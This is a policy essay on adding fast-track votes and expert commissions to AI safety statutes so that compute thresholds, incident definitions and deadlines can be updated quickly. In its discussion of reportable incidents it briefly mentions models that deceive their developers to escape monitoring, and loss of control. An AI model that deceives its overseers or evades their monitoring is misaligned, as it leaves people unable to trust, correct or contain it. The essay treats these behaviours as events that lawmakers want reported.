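# Fast-track votes and commissions for updating AI safety rules

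## Why AI safety rules need an update procedure, and what a legislature can commit to in advance

AI safety laws typically require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for managing the risks, and report serious incidents. Legislators use numbers, tests and definitions to specify who the law covers and what counts as compliance. Many laws use a compute threshold, which means they apply when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations. Such details can be wrong within months, and legislatures seldom amend a statute that fast. One remedy is to include in the law a procedure for changing it quickly. The procedure guarantees an up-or-down vote, in which members accept or reject a proposal as a whole, and may also have an expert commission draft the proposal.

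A rule can go wrong by covering too much. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold dates from 2023, when few models came near it. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). France and Germany had already been pressing for a higher threshold for some time to reduce the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

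California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, may have the opposite fault. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework but sets no real standard for what the framework must contain. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a bare document in general terms, and that the act offers no realistic way to make the company do better. Anthropic, another frontier developer, backed the law in 2025 because it considered the risks still too vague for anything firmer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now calls for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release. He changed his mind largely because of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability showed, less than a year after the law passed, that the danger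 was real.

Not everyone agrees that the California rule is too loose. Amodei runs a company that the stricter rules would cover, which is a reason both to trust his judgement and to doubt it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the companies "can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). So an update procedure has to work while people dispute whether to tighten a rule (make it stricter or wider in reach) or relax it, and it may be used to do either.

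Waiting for certainty does not solve the problem either. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A legislature that acts early will probably regulate the wrong thing, but if it waits, the harm may already be done. An update procedure is meant to let it act early and correct the rules later. How much Congress needs one depends on how well it can correct rules by its ordinary methods.

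### How a bill becomes law, and where it stalls

Changing a number in a federal statute requires another statute, which must go through every step of passing a bill. The bill goes first to a committee in the House or the Senate, which can hold hearings, revise the text in a session called a markup, and report it to the full chamber. Most bills die in committee, without anyone having to vote against them. *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* (2003), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes this inaction as one of committees' most important contributions, because it separates the few measures that deserve the chamber's time from the many that do not. But committee inaction can also hold up a bill that many members want. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Ted Cruz, the chair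 of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar conceded that the committee would not act on AI safety before the November election. Cruz said the two sides had not agreed on a bill.

A bill that gets out of committee needs time on the floor, and the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, could not simply call a vote on their own AI bill, and in the same week they were publicly pressing the leaders to hold one, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

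A bill faces a further obstacle in the Senate, the filibuster. Senate rules set no general limit on debate, so opponents can prevent a final vote by talking, or by making clear that they would. Ending debate requires a motion called cloture, which needs 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can stop a bill that 59 support. The Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, but they could have at most 56 votes in the new Senate, according to a November 19 letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat. That would leave them at least four votes short of cloture on a party-line bill.

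Both chambers then have to pass the same text, and the president can sign it or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators if all of them vote. The 60 votes needed to end a filibuster would therefore be seven short of an override. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the veto as the fact that will shape any AI bill in the new Congress, since the administration prefers light-touch regulation.

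### What an agency can do without a vote

Congress can avoid some of these later votes by letting an executive agency fill in the details. The agency follows steps set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, and anyone may comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments and answer the important ones before publishing a final rule, which normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A White House office reviews the more significant rules before they are published. People harmed by a rule can then sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a step or reasoned badly.

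Letting an agency make and update the rules is attractive for technical matters. Bullock compares an Illinois law on AI audits, which gives no agency express power to make rules, with a federal draft that would. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and little else. Because AI companies choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects the auditors to compete by being lenient. Under the federal draft, an agency could license auditors, revoke their licences, police conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for audits, which it could later revise without going back to Congress.

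An agency with the power to update the rules may not use it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, through a delegated act. Experts and governments had urged it to do so, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to a change. In the United States, the Commerce Department would hold this power, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally sounded sceptical of AI safety concerns. A new administration can also reverse the last one's rules by following the same procedure. Agencies are also limited to the powers their statutes give them. Bullock observes that American courts have recently been strict with agencies that interpret their powers broadly, and therefore wants Congress to state important powers explicitly. Only Congress can then change those provisions.

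### Binding a later decision

A precommitment procedure is a rule, set in law now, that binds or tries to bind how a legislature will handle a later decision. Writers usually introduce the idea with a story that the political theorist Jon Elster made famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew plug their own ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship is past. He knows that he will later want something he now thinks disastrous, so he takes away his own ability to choose it.

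Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today for some future date but no longer looks best when that date arrives, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In an example Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave in 1977, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People build there anyway, because they can foresee that once the houses are there, paying for defences will be the government's better choice.

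An AI rule could go the same way. Suppose legislators agree in 2027 to lower a compute threshold whenever tests show that smaller models have become dangerous, and in 2029 the tests show this. By then, the companies that the lower threshold would cover are identifiable and have employees and lobbyists, while the general public does not know that the change would protect it. Members who sincerely meant to follow the evidence find reasons to wait. Relaxing a rule can also be hard. Even if a threshold plainly covers harmless models, few members will want to vote for looser AI rules in the month after an accident, and large developers that can afford the paperwork may not mind if smaller rivals cannot.

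A legislature that commits itself in advance hopes to guarantee a vote, so that a proposal cannot die because a committee ignored it. It also hopes to leave less room for holding out, where a committee chair or 41 senators withhold consent that others need until they get something in return. Finally, it hopes to take a hard decision as one package, so that members who would each strike the item that hurts their own district have to weigh the whole list at once.

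No outside body can hold Congress to a fast-track procedure it has enacted. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and the Congressional Research Service explains that such a procedure has only the force of a chamber rule, even when it is written into a statute. Either chamber may waive, suspend or ignore it, and no court will enforce it. In the House, a majority can set the procedure aside by passing a resolution from the Rules Committee. The Senate ordinarily waives it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, so the procedure is probably harder to set aside there. Even so, a Senate majority can overturn the chamber's rules by setting a new precedent, as majorities did in 2013 and 2017 to end filibusters of nominations.

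Elster later came to doubt that the Ulysses story suits politics at all. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that constitutional rules often work less like a man tying himself up than like one group tying up another. That describes the AI case rather well, because the majority that writes an update procedure in 2027 will be setting terms for members it has never met, some of whom will want the rules gone. The procedure can change what happens by default, so that opponents who would otherwise win by doing nothing have to either act in public to prevent a vote or cast one.

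The simpler of the two main designs is the fast track, which the Congressional Research Service also calls an expedited procedure. The statute defines a narrow class of measures and provides for a timely vote on each by limiting how long a committee may hold it, limiting debate and usually forbidding amendments. Because debate is limited, a filibuster can't block the measure, and a simple majority is enough to pass it in the Senate. The measure is usually a joint resolution, which becomes law the same way a bill does, so the president can veto it. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the procedure is meant to get members a vote, not to guarantee that the measure passes.

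The other design adds a commission before the fast-track vote. Experts from outside the legislature study the question and draft a single package of changes, which Congress must accept or reject as a whole, without amending it. Congress used this method to close military bases, since nearly everyone agreed that the country had too many but hardly any members would accept a closure in their own district. For AI, the package might contain a new threshold, a revised list of tests and a changed definition.

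Both designs remove safeguards, which creates three risks. The first is that deliberation may suffer, because members find mistakes through committee hearings and amendments. The second is capture, meaning control or steady influence over a public decision by the interests it is supposed to regulate. Whoever drafts a proposal that nobody can amend holds a good deal of power, and Thomas Massie, a Republican representative who is leaving Congress, has already complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The third is that a procedure that looks neutral may in practice serve only deregulation. The Congressional Research Service found in 2003 that Congress had mostly used fast tracks for resolutions disapproving actions proposed by the executive branch, which is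 a warning to anyone who wants a fast track for adding protections.

### Federal AI law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, and Congress has several serious proposals before it.

The most developed proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Bullock judged it the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written because of that ban. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Trahan cosponsored. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan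 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which increase with the developer's size and again include audits and incident reports.

Other members have proposed narrower measures. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI, while Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The SAFE AI Act is newer and broader, but its sponsors have released only an outline and are still working on the text. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the act would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to go further. Jacobs also promises a law "built to adapt as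 the technology changes".

Meanwhile, the executive branch has improvised. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock objects that, whether or not the danger justified the order, officials had to use powers not designed for AI, and the company got no due process.

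None of the pending bills is likely to become law in its present form. Any that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. They will have more allies than before. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, promises immediate guardrails and a longer-term framework that can keep pace with the technology (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). In the House, Moran and two Democrats are starting a caucus on AI safety. But President Trump, who has called the alarm over AI a "hoax", can veto bills until January 2029. A fast track would let later changes bypass the committees and the filibuster, but the law creating it must first get past both, and past the president.

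## Choosing which parts of an AI law may be changed quickly

The drafter of a fast track must first decide which changes it covers. A fast track that covers the whole AI law lets a bare majority repeal the law after a few hours of debate, while one that covers only the format of a reporting form is of little use.

Drafters need to consider both how fast a provision goes out of date and whether a change would keep the original agreement working or replace it with a new one. Moving a threshold so that it still catches the models legislators had in mind keeps that agreement working, but turning a duty to publish a safety plan into a duty to get a licence makes a new law, however urgent the reason.

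### What ages, and how fast

Compute thresholds are the part of an AI law best suited to quick change because they go out of date fastest. Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, so the law uses the number of training operations instead. That number is a fair guide only while a given amount of computation produces the same level of ability, and it produces more every year. A new threshold is also easy to vote on, since one number replaces another and members can see exactly what they are accepting.

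The rule for counting belongs in the same class. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. Developers can also improve a model in ways that such a count may miss, for example by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The same statutory number would then correspond to a more capable model.

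Revenue and spending thresholds go out of date more slowly. Under the July bill, a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Inflation and training costs will gradually make these figures outdated, but a statute can adjust for inflation automatically, as with the $500 million revenue test that Anthropic (2026) proposes in its Advanced AI Framework. Lobbying is a harder problem, because a money threshold determines which identifiable companies have to comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June 2026 discussion draft required a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. Seven weeks later, the bill had no such floor for its lowest tier, so it would cover a laboratory with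 a huge training run and no income. That was a decision about who should be regulated, and a later one would draw the same lobbying. Quick change is reasonable here if the statute limits how far the figures can move.

Required tests go out of date almost as fast as compute thresholds, but a legislature does better to keep them out of the statute than to vote on them quickly, because its members have no particular skill in choosing a test for hacking ability. The July bill leaves the choice to independent verification organisations, private auditors that the Commerce Department would license. Applicants must submit their benchmarks and methods, with a plan for keeping them up to date, and the department must revoke the licence if technology makes the methods obsolete. A test can therefore change without a vote or a new regulation. This arrangement depends on competent auditors, and Anthropic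 concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

The definition of a reportable incident is still unsettled, as the federal drafting shows. Unlike state laws, the June draft did not require actual harm and did not cover models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The July bill put deception back in, alongside loss of control, theft of a model's weights (the trained model's numerical values) and harm from a catastrophic risk. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing models, prompted by an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). New kinds of incident will keep turning up, so a list of reportable events suits quick change. However, developers face a penalty for failing to report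 a listed event, so they need clear notice of each addition.

The bill also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Technical progress does not make this threshold wrong, because it is a moral and political judgement. Changes to it should therefore go through the ordinary process.

The right length for a waiting period depends on how quickly officials can work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a government centre must evaluate a model before release, but the developer may release it anyway if the centre misses its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staff and tools, and a deadline that suited a well-funded centre could become a formality after a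 budget cut. Reporting intervals may also need to change. Anthropic proposes a risk report every six months but expects that faster progress may call for more frequent ones. The deadline and the reporting interval are both simple numbers that Congress could change quickly. But shortening the wait to two days would effectively abolish the evaluation, so the statute needs a minimum that only an ordinary bill can lower.

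Penalties go out of date slowly, but a flat fine loses force as companies grow. The July bill sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That is about 22 percent of daily revenue for a company at the bottom of the very large tier, which takes in about $4.6 million a day, but less than 1 percent for a company with $50 billion a year, which takes in $137 million a day. Anthropic proposes scaling penalties with global revenue, which would remove most of the need for updates. There is good reason to keep penalties out of a fast track in any case, because someone could quietly gut a safety law by leaving every duty in place and cutting the fine to a trivial sum.

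The remaining part is the core duty, such as the duty to write a safety framework and follow it. The fast track excludes it because it goes out of date most slowly and changing it reopens the original bargain. The drawback is that a fast track limited to numbers and lists could not fix the main complaint about California's law, which is that its core duty requires too little of developers. But a procedure that lets 51 senators strengthen the core duty would normally also let 51 senators delete it, and most supporters of a safety law would probably rather keep a weak duty than risk that.

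Some changes only correct drafting errors. The July bill defines its terms in paragraphs numbered 1 to 22, but later sections refer to them by letter, so the power to change the compute threshold cites a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. Although a reader can work out that the twelfth letter means the twelfth paragraph, a court should not have to. A fast track for such technical corrections would be uncontroversial.

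### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

Suppose training a model to have a certain ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, takes *C* operations today. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same ability will take *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. After roughly 15 months, the training compute needed would fall below even the European threshold of 10^25.

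If a legislature set a threshold of 10^26 operations because models trained with that much computation had become dangerous, two years later the law would miss equally dangerous models trained with one thirty-sixth as much. This assumes that the average gain in efficiency applies to the dangerous ability, and nobody knows whether it does. But even if efficiency improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, such models would need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, a ninth of the threshold.

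This has apparently begun to happen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. California, New York and the July bill all set their thresholds at 10^26, so if Kaplan counts computation as they do, some of the world's most capable models fall below the threshold.

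A developer with a model below the threshold is still subject to some rules if it has also trained one above it, because that makes it a frontier developer. But under the July bill, its safety framework has to cover only the models above the threshold, called frontier models. The bill's emergency orders also apply only to frontier models, so the Commerce Secretary could not use them to stop a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

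A fixed threshold can also cover a model that poses no serious risk. A company that enters the field late might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model with methods two years out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a leading laboratory could match that model with about 5.6 × 10^24 operations. The latecomer would have to report to the government on a mediocre model, while the laboratory could train a better one without having to report it. Such cases become more common as computing gets cheaper, because more companies can afford a training run of any given size. This is much of the problem with Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations.

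Raising the compute threshold would exempt the latecomer, but also more of the leading laboratories' models. Lowering it would cover those models along with many harmless ones. No single compute threshold separates the two cases correctly, so a power to update the threshold should include a power to change what it measures. Anthropic suggests that a test of capabilities may eventually have to replace or supplement the compute threshold. The drawback is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards.

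A statute could instead lower the threshold automatically by a set factor each year. This would avoid votes, but the right factor is too uncertain, so someone has to review the evidence and decide. Assuming threefold rather than sixfold annual improvement would make the threshold four times higher after two years and sixteen times higher after four.

### Who may change what

Existing laws and bills give that decision to quite different people.

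| Law or bill | Who may change what | Direction | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, section 3(f) | A Commerce Department official may change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Up only | Review at least every two years; public notice and comment; at least 180 days before effect |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, section 3(b) | The same official may change the minimum contents of safety frameworks | Either | Review at least once a year; public notice and comment |
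| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | The head of a federal AI centre recommends changes to key definitions | Either | Yearly from 2028; Congress must legislate |
| California, SB 53 | The state's Department of Technology recommends changes to key definitions | Either | Yearly from 2027; the legislature must act |
| New York, RAISE Act | The state may make rules that carry out the law | Within the limits of the statute | State rulemaking |
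| EU AI Act, Article 51 | The European Commission may change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks | Either | Delegated act; three months for objections |
| EU AI Act, Articles 6 and 7 | The Commission may change the list of high-risk uses and the exemptions from it | Either, but a change that narrows the law may not lower overall protection | Delegated act; three months for objections |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Congress may approve a new definition of the systems covered | Either | Joint resolution |

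The table's first row is the clearest example of a one-way clause. Section 3(f) of the July bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, who would have to decide every two years whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

The clause's criteria can justify either raising or lowering the thresholds. The official must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, and inflation. Inflation is a reason to raise the money thresholds, while better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, as the arithmetic above shows. But the official could not adopt a compute threshold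 of 10^25 even if the evidence supported it.

The 180-day delay is odd too. Laws usually delay a new rule to give people time to comply, but companies need no preparation for a rule that only releases them from duties. The delay would make more sense if the clause could also lower the threshold, but it would then be harmful. A cut decided at the first two-year review would take effect after about two and a half years. By then, if the computation needed fell sixfold a year, the dangerous model would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Writing the rule and hearing comments would take additional time.

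The risk that an official will overuse the power to lower the threshold justifies limiting that power, but not withholding it entirely. Subjecting a company to audits and fines is more serious than releasing it from them, and elected members arguably ought to answer for it. An official who could lower the threshold without limit could bring hundreds of small developers under the law with no vote in Congress. The sponsors' summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which suggests that they had such worries in mind. But letting an official only raise the threshold makes the rule easy to relax and as hard to tighten as any other statute is to pass. Congress would have to pass a new bill to lower the threshold, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the original to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

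Under the earlier draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have recommended each year whether to update the key definitions, in whichever direction the evidence supported, but Congress could have ignored the advice. The Cato Institute notes that all the provisions on the centre would have expired after three years, so a law passed at the end of 2026 would have produced perhaps two rounds of recommendations. When the sponsors turned the draft into a bill, they gave an official real power to change the thresholds, but in only one direction.

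The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, so neither the federal official nor a state could have applied such duties to a dangerous model below the threshold. Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version does not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An upward-only clause would do less harm in that version, since a state could act where the federal official could not. The verb in the threshold clause still matters, because "increase" would let the official only raise the threshold, while "adjust" would also let the official lower it.

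California's approach is close to that of the June draft. The Department of Technology must report every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. Changing the definitions then requires a bill, and the legislature does not have to vote on one. New York's RAISE Act lets the state make rules to carry out the statute, but that power does not normally extend to replacing a number that the statute fixes.

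### The European floor

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the Commission much wider powers. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the reasons listed include algorithmic improvements and better hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. Under Article 97, it consults experts from the member states, adopts the change, and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Either body can block the change within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

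Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above the threshold. Under Article 52, a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. These case-by-case decisions would suit both the efficient laboratory and the inefficient latecomer without changing the threshold, but they take more staff and lead to more disputes than a fixed number does.

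Articles 6 and 7 cover the list of uses that count as high-risk, such as sorting job applications. The Commission may add a use in one of the listed fields if it is at least as risky as those already on the list. It may remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 6 exempts some systems within the listed uses, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission *may* add or modify exemptions for systems that reliable evidence shows are harmless, and it *must* delete an exemption when such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. No change to the exemptions may reduce the overall level of protection.

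This floor is less restrictive than a clause allowing only stricter rules, because the Commission can still remove a pointless requirement. Its weakness is the word "overall", which lets the Commission set a loss of protection in one place against a gain in another. The Commission also makes the first judgement of whether protection has fallen. A court could review that judgement, but would probably defer somewhat to the Commission on technical questions.

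The ban on lowering protection also does not cover the compute threshold in Article 51. If the Commission raised the threshold above 10^25 floating-point operations, as France and Germany want, it would have to show that the new figure reflected the state of the art, but it would not have to show anything about safety as such. The act therefore sets stricter limits on changing the list of high-risk uses than on changing the threshold for the most powerful models. A legislature that wants such a ban should decide separately for each power whether the ban covers it.

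### Leaving the decision to Congress, or to the regulator

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to adopt a new definition of the systems the bill covers. The Energy Department would supply the evidence from its testing programme. Its secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and would update it at least once a year, according to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that the bill has no standing system for reporting incidents, so the yearly updates would rely mostly on tests and might miss what happens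 after a model's release.

This design is the closest of these to a fast track because it pairs regular expert advice with a defined measure for Congress to pass. But specifying a joint resolution does not speed up its passage unless the law also sets a timetable and limits debate. Congress would receive new evidence every year but would not have to vote in response.

The strongest proposals of late 2026 instead leave most of the technical detail to a regulator. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors first outlined and have now released as a discussion draft, would require developers to meet government safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require a company to stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence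 before each release of an advanced model. A regulator with such powers can respond to a new danger in the next standard or licence. It can tighten or relax requirements as it sees fit, but it can also do nothing or approve everything.

Even these bills need to define which models they cover, and that definition will become outdated like the others. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. At a rate of sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about fifteenfold in that time. Any compute figure members agreed on at the vote would be badly out of date before most of the act applied.

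A fast-track vote is best suited to changes that an official shouldn't make alone. A statute could let the official move the compute threshold in either direction within a range, say between 10^25 and 10^27, and send any move beyond it to Congress for a quick vote. The same vote could cover the counting rule, the list of reportable incidents, and waiting periods down to a fixed minimum. It would not cover penalties, the number of deaths that makes a risk catastrophic, or the core duty. Congress would need to set the range carefully. If compute grows sixfold a year, the lower end would be out of date in about 15 months, so Congress should expect the first vote early.

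## Writing the fast-track vote: deadlines, debate limits and the ban on amendments

A fast-track statute sets the timetable and debate limits that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lacks. The best-known American example is trade promotion authority, under which Congress agrees in advance to vote promptly and without amendments on bills that implement the president's trade agreements.

The fast-track vote grew out of the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967. American negotiators had agreed to change how customs officers valued certain imports and how the country dealt with dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. Both changes needed legislation, but Congress, which had told the Johnson administration in 1966 not to negotiate on such matters, declined to make them. By the next round, other governments were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance that Congress would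 vote on the result within a definite time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* (2015). The Trade Act of 1974 provided that assurance.

The procedure, set out in section 151 of that act, has not changed since and does not expire. But it covers only agreements that a president signs while a separate grant of authority is in force, and Congress makes those grants for a few years at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* (2016) explains how the procedure works under the latest grant, from 2015.

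### From submission to final vote

The deadlines start running when the president sends Congress the agreement's final text and a draft bill, on a day when both chambers are in session. Because this event has a date, nobody can dispute whether the deadlines have started. But the statute sets no deadline for sending the bill, so the president decides when the process begins. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country agreement, in February 2016, but Congress never voted on it because no president submitted it.

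The majority and minority leaders of each chamber, or members they choose, must then introduce the bill. They do so "by request", meaning they may not support it. A bill therefore can't fail for lack of a sponsor, and both chambers start with the same text, but Congress may spend time on a measure no member wants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* (2015), most fast tracks leave it to any willing member to introduce the measure. That seems sensible when the measure is a single page.

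Committees have 45 days of session to report the bill. If a committee misses the deadline, the bill is automatically taken from it and put on the list of measures ready for the floor. This step, called discharge, stops a committee from killing a bill by ignoring it and forces the committee to make room for the bill in its schedule. More than a quarter of the 54 fast tracks listed in the House's rules manual have no such step. The Arms Export Control Act, for example, gives priority in the House only to resolutions that a committee has already reported, so it speeds up only the measures the committee likes. The Congressional Research Service thinks most omissions of this kind are deliberate.

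Once the bill is out of committee, any member may move to take it up. The motion is privileged, so it can interrupt the chamber's normal business, and members may not debate it. In the House, the bill can reach the floor even if the Rules Committee refuses to schedule it. In the Senate, opponents can't filibuster the motion. Party leaders therefore lose some control of the schedule, and members may have to vote on matters they would rather avoid. Either chamber can still vote not to consider the bill, but it has to do so openly.

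The statute calls for a final vote within 15 session days after the committee stage, but it is unclear how anyone could enforce this deadline if nobody offers the motion or the chamber rejects it. An older statute on reorganising government agencies, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law*, addresses part of this problem by letting a member offer a defeated motion again.

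Debate may last up to 20 hours in each chamber, split evenly between the two sides, and a majority can shorten it. The limit matters little in the House, which can always end debate by majority vote. In the Senate, it removes the need for 60 votes to end debate, so the minority can no longer demand changes in return for letting a bill through. The 20 hours cover only speeches. By a common rule of thumb, votes and other interruptions stretch an hour of debate to an hour and a half, so the full 20 hours would take about 30.

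Members may not amend the bill in committee or on the floor. They also may not move to send it back to committee, which is another way of changing it. For trade, the usual justification is that an amended bill would no longer match the agreement. Another reason, which applies to any fast track, is that if the two chambers pass different texts, they have to negotiate a common one, and no rule can make them agree. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires negotiators who can't agree within 48 hours to report their disagreement, but it provides no further step. The drawback of the ban is that a bill with a mistake must pass with the mistake or fail.

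Some drafters have looked for a compromise between banning amendments and allowing any amendment. One section of the Trade Act lets members amend certain resolutions only by adding or removing the names of countries. A 1997 Senate bill would have allowed amendments to trade bills, but if the two chambers then failed to agree by a deadline, any member could have called for a vote on the president's original text. The idea was clever because members could have improved a bill without putting the final vote at risk, but the Senate never took up the proposal.

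A simple majority of those voting passes the bill. Since a quorum is a majority of members, 27 votes to 24 would be enough in the Senate. Trade bills usually affect tariffs, so the Constitution requires the House to act first, and the Senate then votes on the House's bill instead of its own. Without a clause requiring the second chamber to vote on the first chamber's bill, both could pass identical resolutions with different numbers without enacting either.

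The whole process can take at most 90 days of session, which usually means six months or more. If the two-year Congress ends first, the bill expires and the president has to send it again.

### How committees shape a bill they cannot amend

Much of the work on a trade bill happens before the fast-track deadlines start to run. Under the 2015 law, the president must notify Congress 90 days before opening negotiations and again 90 days before signing an agreement, and must publish the text 60 days before signing. Within 60 days after signing, the president must list the laws that would have to change. The International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, has up to 105 days after signing to report on the likely economic effects. The administration must also send Congress the final text, with a statement of how it would carry out the agreement, at least 30 days before the bill arrives.

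The president's trade representative must consult the committees and a special advisory group in each chamber throughout the talks. In theory, these consultations make up for the ban on amendments. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, interviewed congressional staff about the consultations held from 2002 to 2007, many said the meetings were frequent and informative but felt more like briefings. They often came too late for Congress to influence the talks.

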